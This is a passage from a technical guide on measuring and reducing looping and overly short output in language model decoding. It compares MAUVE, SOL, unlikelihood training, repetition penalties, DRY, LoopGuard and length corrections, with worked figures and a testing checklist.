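Suppose half of the human texts are about sport and half about cooking, but the model writes only about sport. With two clusters, $P$ is (0.5, 0.5) and $Q$ is (1, 0). For $\lambda$ = 0.5, the mixture is (0.75, 0.25), the two divergences are 0.29 and 0.14, and the point on the curve is (0.24, 0.49). The area under the whole curve is 0.28.

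Identical histograms score 1. With the factor 5, the lowest possible score is 1/252, or about 0.004, which occurs when no cluster contains both human and model texts.

### Scores for greedy text and the test against human judgement

MAUVE gave greedy text from GPT-2 XL a score of 0.016, close to the minimum. Pure sampling scored 0.882 and top-p sampling 0.940.

Pillutla and colleagues tested the score against human judgement, using human text and text from eight combinations of a GPT-2 model and a sampling method. 214 crowd workers compared continuations of up to 256 tokens in pairs, with 90 ratings for each of the 36 pairings. The researchers turned these preferences into a ranking and calculated its rank correlation with each automatic measure.

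| Measure | More human-like | More interesting | More sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.738 | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |
| Repetitive texts | −0.167 | −0.143 | −0.071 |

A correlation of 0.952 across eight combinations means that MAUVE's ranking differed from the raters' only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. But all eight used pure or top-p sampling, and none looped in more than about 1% of texts. This explains why the share of repetitive texts predicted the ratings so poorly, and it means the study did not test whether MAUVE scores match people's judgements of looping text. Results for news articles offer some evidence that they do. A trained classifier distinguished greedy articles from human ones with 100% accuracy, and the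 greedy articles had a MAUVE score of 0.005.

High agreement with the human ratings also does not show that a measure detects incoherent text, because a measure that ignores word order can agree with them very well. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-2's embeddings with averages of fixed word vectors, which stay the same when the words of a text are shuffled. Under a stricter calculation that allows for variation between runs, the correlation with ratings of human-likeness rose from 0.857 to 0.928.

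### What an overall score catches and misses

An overall score can reveal faults that a single statistic misses. One such score is MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for texts closer to human writing. Pillutla and colleagues built texts whose first 15% consisted of random tokens, then chose the remaining tokens to bring the perplexity as close as possible to the human value. The resulting texts were unintelligible and had a MAUVE score of only 0.057, even though their perplexity of 12.55 was almost equal to the human 12.60.

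The model that writes only about sport is another such case. Each of its texts could be excellent, of normal length and without loops, so no measure of individual texts would show a problem. MAUVE detects the missing topic because half of the human texts are in a cluster that contains no model texts.

But different faults can produce the same score. A second model could cover both topics as people do, except that half of its texts are loops, all in clusters without human texts. It would also score 0.28, because this case swaps the two histograms, which reflects the curve but leaves the area under it unchanged. The loop rate would distinguish the models, at 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

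Rare failures hardly affect the score. Under the same assumptions, a 10% loop rate gives a score of 0.92, and a 1% rate gives 0.999. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, top-p scores had a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs, several times the effect of the 1% loop rate. But for a service with a million users, looping in 1% of answers would be a serious fault.

MAUVE can also be the wrong measure when variety doesn't matter. Pillutla and colleagues (2023) cite experiments with contrastive search, a decoding method that always picks from a few candidates. People preferred its texts to those from top-p sampling, but its MAUVE scores were lower. Pillutla and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how rarely contrastive search produces the surprising words that occasionally appear in human writing. They recommend MAUVE only when the goal is to match both the quality and the variety of human text.

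An overall score is therefore most useful alongside separate statistics. For example, *GUARD* (2025), which proposes a decoding method, reports both MAUVE and a diversity score based on distinct n-grams.

### Criticism of MAUVE since 2025

A MAUVE score depends on the sample size and settings used to calculate it. The 2023 paper recommends at least 1,000 texts per set, each at least 256 tokens long, and warns that smaller samples give higher scores. According to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same number of texts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, recommends reporting both the sample size and the settings.

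The choice of embedding model can hide loops. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) points out that popular embedding models process only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text by default, so a loop that starts later has no effect on the score. It also finds that weaker embedding models can inflate MAUVE scores.

An older result may show the same problem. Pillutla and colleagues recalculated their 2021 scores with RoBERTa, limited to 256 tokens per text. Greedily decoded text from GPT-2 XL then scored 0.170, and text from pure sampling with the smallest GPT-2 scored almost the same, 0.174. With GPT-2 Large's embeddings of the full texts, the scores were 0.016 and 0.589 respectively.

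Poor models are hard to compare because their scores cluster near the minimum, as *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) notes. For example, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports scores of 0.0096 to 0.0106 for an existing diffusion model and 0.0107 to 0.0142 for its own. The new model scored higher at all four computing budgets, so the ranking may well be right. But all these scores are within about 0.01 of the minimum, so they are a poor guide to how much better the new texts are.

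In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found that MAUVE was still unstable with 5,000 texts. They also replaced tokens near the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the change. The usual embedding comes from the last token, where the beginning of a long text has little influence.

Their alternative, SOL, keeps the hidden states of all the tokens. It projects them onto a random direction, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and sorts the list. It then reduces each list to a single number using random weights, sorts these numbers within each set of texts, and measures the distance between the model's numbers and the human ones. SOL averages this distance over many random directions and weights. A distance of 0 means the two sets match.

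In one experiment, Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced a set of human texts with copies of a single text. Perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9 and the average variety of tokens within each text hardly changed, but SOL's distance rose sharply.

They also compared SOL with the human ratings from 2021. With GPT-2 Large's embeddings, its correlation with human-likeness was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of the eight combinations would produce that difference. With embeddings from Dream, a newer model that reads text in both directions, the correlations were 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE. The rated texts include almost no loops, so these results don't show which score handles loops better. SOL also has MAUVE's main limitation, which is that a single distance can't identify which fault caused it.

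### When shorter texts hide repetition

A single statistic can also mislead, because one failure can hide another. As the section on test settings described, wider beams made GPT-2's output less repetitive largely by making it shorter. In Holtzman and colleagues' counts, the total number of trigrams (3-grams) fell steadily as the beam widened, while the number of distinct trigrams stayed constant and far below the human level.

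If a set of texts contains 10,000 trigrams, of which 1,000 are distinct, distinct-3 is 0.1. If wider beams cut the total to 5,000 and 1,000 are still distinct, distinct-3 doubles to 0.2, although the texts contain no additional variety.

Riley and Chiang found the same pattern when they shortened source sentences. With the complete sentence, the share of unique n-grams in each output almost matched that of human translations. But given only the first 10% of a sentence about a child born in New Delhi, one model wrote "A child, a child, a child" and kept repeating the phrase.

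Repetition and output length both fell as the beam widened. Riley and Chiang suspect that the shorter outputs explain the lower repetition, but they did not compare outputs of equal length to check.

They also point out that a model that ignores the text so far, like the "tick" and "tock" model in the previous section, fails in both ways, because greedy decoding repeats one word and the most probable output is empty. A wide enough search finds the empty output instead of the repetition, but both are unusable.

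To detect such a trade-off, a tester can count both failures in the same texts. In this invented example, each beam width produced 100 texts, and no text both looped and ended too early:

| Beam width | Looping | Too short | Neither | Loop rate among texts that are not too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 42% |
| 64 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25% |

The overall loop rate fell from 40% to 10%, but the number of usable texts also fell, from 55 to 30. Even the drop from 42% to 25% may not be a real improvement, because the wider beam may have ended early on the prompts that would otherwise have produced loops. A fairer comparison uses only prompts for which both widths produced at least, say, 100 tokens, and measures repetition in the first 100 tokens of each text. The tester should also report how many prompts this leaves out.

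Early termination can distort MAUVE in the same way. With the smallest GPT-2, beam search scored 0.021 at a width of 4 and 0.366 at a width of 8, and blocking repeated 4-grams hardly changed either score (0.026 and 0.341). Pillutla and colleagues also found that MAUVE generally falls as texts get longer, so some of the gain from the wider beam may come from shorter output. Without the length ratio and loop rate at each width, we can't tell whether the wider beam produced better texts or only shorter ones.

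## Choosing a remedy and checking what it costs

Every remedy changes the model or the decoding for all texts, including those that had no fault. A penalty that stops loops can also spoil a correct answer that requires repetition. A tester therefore needs to know how much rarer the fault has become and what has got worse. Earlier sections covered higher temperatures for reasoning models and self-terminating models for endless text. The remedies below deal with loops and with texts that end too early.

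### Retraining with unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the standard loss when the model gives probability to wrong repeats. Welleck and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 1, a wrong repeat with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01.

This version still trains the model only on human text. In a second, sequence-level version, the model is given 50 words of human text and generates the next 100 by greedy decoding. The loss then penalises each token that belongs to a repeated n-gram in that continuation. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training.

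| Training | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Unlikelihood on human text | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Unlikelihood on the model's own text | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | – |

Using both versions raised perplexity from 25.64 to 26.72, so the typical probability of a token in human text fell by 4%. Using only the version that trains on the model's own text did not raise perplexity.

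Crowd workers preferred text from the model retrained with both versions to the standard model's text in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search, which made the standard model especially repetitive. When the standard model used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 instead, they preferred the retrained model in only 59% of comparisons, which could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers did clearly prefer the retrained model, choosing it in 83% of these comparisons. For a product that already uses sampling, the 82% figure probably overstates the benefit.

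*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2020) extended the method to dialogue, where models also copy too much from the conversation and overuse common words.

### Blocking and penalising repeated tokens

Anyone who can't retrain a model can still change its token scores during decoding. The strictest method is n-gram blocking, which forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With n = 4, an article could use the phrase "the Bank of England" only once.

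Three milder methods lower the scores of tokens that have already occurred. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, however often the token has occurred. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. A multiplicative penalty, often called a repetition penalty, divides positive scores by a number such as 1.1 and multiplies negative scores by it.

The multiplicative penalty is flawed because its effect changes when you add the same number to every score, even though this leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a repeated token has a score of 12. A penalty of 1.1 lowers it to 10.9, a drop of 1.1. If all the model's scores were 14 lower, the same token would have a score of −2, and the penalty would lower it to −2.2, a drop of only 0.2. The same setting can therefore have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

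### Why a bounded penalty can fail

Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, a model can't leave a loop once every token that continues it has a probability of at least 0.9. A presence penalty of 1 raises that threshold only to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. In Chen and Wang's tests, a typical loop token had a probability of at least 0.997 after 200 copies in every model, which is above both thresholds.

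A penalty that keeps growing will eventually exceed any fixed lead in score. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence lowers the loop token's score by 18 after 36 copies, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 66 million. Chen and Wang proved that such a penalty ends every loop under top-p sampling, as long as the tokens that haven't occurred yet keep some minimum share of the probability.

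Some software counts only recent occurrences. By default, llama.cpp counts those in the last 64 tokens. If a 24-token phrase repeats, a token that occurs once in the phrase can appear at most three times in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts at most 1.5 from its logit.

In ten of the eleven models, 77% to 100% of the test phrases had no exit from repetition under a presence penalty of 1, and 56% to 99% had none under the windowed frequency penalty. Every phrase had an exit under a frequency penalty that counted the whole text.

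A frequency penalty grows with each occurrence of a token, so it most heavily penalises commas, line breaks and other tokens that every text needs. With a penalty of 0.1 per occurrence, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the items requested in the structured prompts, compared with 66% under its default settings.

A bounded penalty can still be useful, perhaps because it prevents some loops from starting. Among Qwen3-4B's 360 structured texts, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens reduced the number with loops from 75 to 31 and raised the share of requested items produced from 34% to 53%. In 22 texts, however, a loop still ran to the length limit.

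### Penalising the continuation of a copy

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", leaves a token alone unless it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. If the last $m$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed that passage loses:

$$\lambda\, b^{\,m-a} \quad \text{for } m \ge a$$

The usual settings are $\lambda$ = 0.8, $b$ = 1.75 and $a$ = 2. Suppose a story already contains "He looked out at the sea." and the model has written "He looked out" again. Three words match, so the penalty on "at" is 1.4, which divides its odds by about 4. If the model repeats the sentence as far as "sea", six words match, and the penalty on the full stop is 7.5, which divides its odds by about 1,800.

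*Don't Repeat Yourself* measures how often a new token extends a copy of at least four tokens. Across three small models, this happened at 12.4% of steps without a remedy and at 6.5% with DRY. A control that penalised randomly chosen tokens equally often hardly changed the rate (12.1%). The reduction therefore comes from penalising the right tokens, not from disturbing the model in general.

They also compared the remedies on Llama-3-70B using three benchmarks. MT-Bench rates chat answers from 1 to 10, MMLU contains questions from many school and university subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

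| Remedy | Steps that extend a copy | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| n-gram blocking | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

Blocking removed the most copying but also did the most damage. It is unclear how strict the blocking was, because the paper lists n = 4 for its main tests, but a ban on repeated 4-grams should have reduced the first column to zero.

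In a separate test with human readers, 64% preferred the formatting produced with DRY, and 8% preferred the formatting produced with the multiplicative penalty. Readers complained that the multiplicative penalty broke bulleted lists and led to wrong speaker names.

### Where DRY stops working

DRY protects formatting with a list of sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend across a breaker, and breakers are never penalised, so a model can reuse speaker labels and table layouts.

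The exceptions also limit the penalty. If the longest stretch without a breaker has $g$ tokens, at most $g-1$ tokens can match. With the usual settings, this caps the penalty at 1.4 for $g = 4$, 4.3 for $g = 6$ and 13.1 for $g = 8$. In a JSON record such as {"name": "Ana", "paid": false}, the stretches between colons and quotation marks are very short. DRY is therefore weakest on structured output, where loops are most common.

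Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences and repeating them. They counted how many phrases with no exit under top-p sampling still had none with DRY. The count was 385 of 410 with a colon after every four tokens, 249 of 407 with one after every six, and 1 of 415 with one after every eight. With semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY opened an exit in all 2,843 phrases.

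The same limit appeared in freely generated text. Six models together produced 199 loops despite DRY, and no loop had more than seven consecutive tokens without a breaker.

In Chen and Wang's tests, removing the breakers eliminated these loops in both models but reduced the number of valid JSON outputs from 14 to 8 out of 45 for Qwen3-4B and from 12 to 5 out of 45 for Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs came from only three prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Don't Repeat Yourself* found a likely reason for the drop in another model. Without breakers, DRY penalised a format-required token at 28.4% of steps, compared with 1.2% with breakers.

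### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's own solution keeps the breakers and adds a second penalty based on the number of copies. For each candidate token, the software counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before it. If there are $c$ such places, the token loses:

$$0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2} \quad \text{for } c \ge 2$$

This count term ignores breakers when matching and also penalises them. It grows from 0.8 for two places to 7.2 for four and 64.8 for six. The largest penalty needed to make an alternative available for any test phrase was 37.6, so six places are enough for all of them. Reaching six places takes about ten copies of a seven-token phrase.

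The term can either work alongside DRY, in which case the larger of the two penalties applies, or replace DRY's penalty on long matches. The table combines five models, each with 360 structured outputs, and its last two columns are averages across the models.

| Settings | Texts with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | Requested items produced | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 of 1,800 | 319 | 43% | 31% |
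| DRY | 167 | 150 | 50% | 37% |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 49% | 42% |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 46% | 42% |

Adding the count term to DRY ended every loop before the limit. But the models still produced only about half of the requested items, and most JSON outputs were still invalid, so loops were evidently just one of several faults.

Chen and Wang cite *LZ Penalty* (2025) by Ginart and colleagues, which bases a different penalty on LZ77, a compression method that gzip uses. They also cite *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), which compares remedies in a working system.

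### What DRY and the count term cost

Mathematical derivations repeat expressions from one line to the next, and DRY begins to penalise a repeat after only a few tokens. Chen and Wang measured DRY's effect on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

| Model and test | Default | DRY | DRY and count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
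| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. With the count term alone, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the default on all four tests, so the drop comes from DRY's penalty on long matches.

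This seems to contradict the unchanged GSM8K score for Llama-3-70B. The larger model may be better at finding another way to write an expression, and GSM8K problems need shorter derivations than MATH-500. The look-back distance was also shorter for Llama, at 1,024 tokens compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's tests. With 1,024 tokens, Qwen regained 5 points on MATH-500 but still scored 9.2 points below the default.

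DRY also prevents repetition that the user has asked for. On the 12 copying tasks described earlier, success fell from 95% to 10% for Llama and from 91% to 12% for Qwen. Adding the count term made no difference there. On a stricter set of 16 tasks, the count term alone did better than DRY but much worse than the default:

| Successful copies out of 160 | Default | DRY | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
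| Qwen3-4B | 126 | 29 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 120 | 17 | 62 |

DRY lowered scores even on tasks where loops were almost absent under default settings. On the 24 structured tasks with known answers, the score for correct records fell from 31.3% to 18.6% for Qwen and from 31.5% to 24.8% for Llama.

Chen and Wang recommend DRY with the count term for long lists of new items, and the count term alone for reasoning and copying. Their results support this choice for models of up to 9 billion parameters. For larger models, the only evidence on DRY's drawbacks comes from the three benchmarks above.

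### Removing the loop from the model's memory

*LoopGuard* edits the key-value cache, where the model stores its earlier calculations, rather than the token scores. When it detects a loop, it deletes the repeated passages from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which contain the start of the instructions, a sparse sample of the older text, and some recent text from outside the loop.

The researchers tested LoopGuard with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. On the name-extraction prompts, Qwen3-1.7B's loop rate fell from 100% to 1.3%, and its average output shrank from 2,495 to 1,326 tokens. Deleting stored text could remove facts that the model needs later, but on questions that require combining facts from several documents, the score was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the complete cache.

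The loop rate isn't a fully independent test of LoopGuard, because both use the same two thresholds. LoopGuard detects windows in which fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct or which compress to less than 12% of their size. The loop rate counts a text if the whole text falls below either threshold and runs almost to the length limit. A text that rambles just above both thresholds would therefore count as repaired. The shorter outputs suggest that many texts did improve, but the main results don't show whether the extracted names were correct.

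### Correcting the score for length

When beam search returns texts that are too short, the usual remedy is to change how it ranks them. Length normalisation divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. A word reward adds a fixed amount $\gamma$ for each token:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{T}, \qquad \text{rewarded score} = \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma T$$

In the earlier greeting example, the empty output had a probability of 0.20 and "Good morning" had 0.18. Counting the end token, their lengths are 1 and 3. The normalised scores are −1.61 and −0.57, so "Good morning" now ranks first.

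Murray and Chiang compared both corrections in their Russian–English system:

| Ranking | BLEU, width 10 | Length ratio | BLEU, width 1,000 | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24.9 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 0.98 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

They set the reward, $\gamma$, by repeatedly translating about a thousand sentences, raising it if the outputs were shorter on average than the human translations and lowering it if they were longer. At a beam width of 10, the best value was 0.35 for English to French and 1.20 for French to English. For French to English, it fell to 0.97 at a width of 200. Anyone who changes the model or the beam width therefore has to set the reward again.

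A correct average length does not guarantee a good translation. Stahlberg and Byrne added length normalisation to exact search on about half of their test sentences, which raised the length ratio from 0.74 to 1.03 and BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4. Beam search with a width of 10 and no length correction still scored slightly higher, at 37.0, even though it only approximates the search for the most probable text.

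Both corrections can also favour loops. Suppose a 20-token translation has an average log-probability of −0.51 per token, and a second text adds an 80-token loop to it, with each added token having a probability of 99%. The normalised score improves from −0.51 to −0.11. With a reward of 0.7 per token, the rewarded score rises from 3.8 to 59. Loops are rare in translation, so the danger is greatest in open-ended text. A tester who corrects for length should also check the loop rate.

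### Guiding the search with a classifier

Yoshida and colleagues avoid a fixed preference for length. Their beam search ranks each partial text by how probable it is and by how likely it is to lead to a good result:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

A separate classifier estimates the second term. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate after that token and divides it by the estimate before it. Over a whole text, all the estimates cancel except the last and the first, which is the same for every candidate, so the classifier's earlier errors don't accumulate.

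In the greeting example, suppose the classifier gives the empty output a 1% chance of being good and "Good morning" a 90% chance. The products are 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 and 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162, so the search returns the greeting.

As an earlier section reported, human raters preferred this method to ordinary beam search with LLaMA-7B. Avoiding empty outputs does not explain the whole gain. Even when ordinary beam search returned some text, the guided answer scored higher on automatic quality in 60% of cases and lower in 19%. However, the scoring model also labelled the classifier's training examples, so the human ratings are better evidence.

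### Better statistics, worse text

A remedy can improve the statistic it targets without improving the text. Yoshida and colleagues made beam search produce translations exactly as long as the human ones, which guarantees a length ratio of 1. Ordinary beam search often reached that length mid-sentence, as in "Andrada said, 'It's not going to". Adding a classifier that estimated the remaining length produced complete sentences more often.

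At a beam width of 5, BLEU was nearly the same for ordinary search (17.4) and guided search (17.3). BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, was higher for guided search (63.9) than for ordinary search (59.9). Both methods used the length of the human translation, which a real system would not know.

A remedy can also replace exact loops with near-copies. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's structured texts with an exact loop fell from 12.2% to 2.2%. But the share that had no exact loop and consisted mostly of lines nearly duplicating an earlier one rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. Counting both kinds, repetitive texts fell from 21.1% to 14.4%, a reduction of about a third. Counting only exact loops would give a reduction of more than four fifths.

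In another test, the prompts asked for a fixed note of more than 25 tokens in every record. Under DRY, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, so the copies no longer matched exactly. Counting exact copies would make these texts seem less repetitive, but they all failed the task. With default settings, the average scores were 37.8% for Qwen and 24.8% for Llama.

### A before-and-after check

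The table lists what each remedy should improve and what may get worse.

| Remedy | Should improve | Also measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | seq-rep-4 with unchanged decoding | Perplexity, and whether repetition falls below the human value |
| n-gram blocking | seq-rep-n and loop rate | Accuracy, names and set phrases |
| Presence, frequency and multiplicative penalties | Loop rate | Formatting and the share of requested items |
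| DRY | Loop rate | Mathematics and requested repetition |
| Count term | Loops that reach the limit | Requested repetition and near-copies |
| LoopGuard | Loop rate and non-termination ratio | Tasks that depend on much earlier text |
| Length normalisation and word rewards | Length ratio and empty rate | Loop rate and translation quality |
| Guided search | Empty rate and complete answers | Running time and ratings from people |

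Before changing anything:

1. Count loops, early ends and texts that reach the limit separately, on prompts like those that users will send. If the fault is absent, leave the settings alone.
2. Collect prompts on which the remedy could do harm, such as mathematics, copying, structured output and ordinary requests that never loop.
3. Set aside some prompts for choosing the strength of the remedy, and don't use them in the final test.
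4. Choose at least one measure of success that the remedy doesn't itself use.

After applying the remedy:

1. Run the same prompts with the same length limit, and change nothing else.
2. Compare every statistic with its human value or, for structured tasks, with the correct answers.
3. Count the texts that improved and the texts that got worse. On GSM8K, Llama got 157 problems wrong with DRY that it had solved without it, and solved about 90 that it had missed. The net loss of 5.1 points hides most of these changes, although some of them are due to chance.
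4. Read a sample of the texts that changed, including some that no rule flagged.

The choice of remedy depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose loops ruin 2 in 100 answers and DRY prevents half of them, saving one answer per 100. If 10 in 100 requests are hard mathematics problems and DRY lowers accuracy on them by 14 percentage points, it spoils 1.4 answers per 100. Switching DRY on for every request would then spoil more answers than it saved, but switching it on only for long lists might still help.
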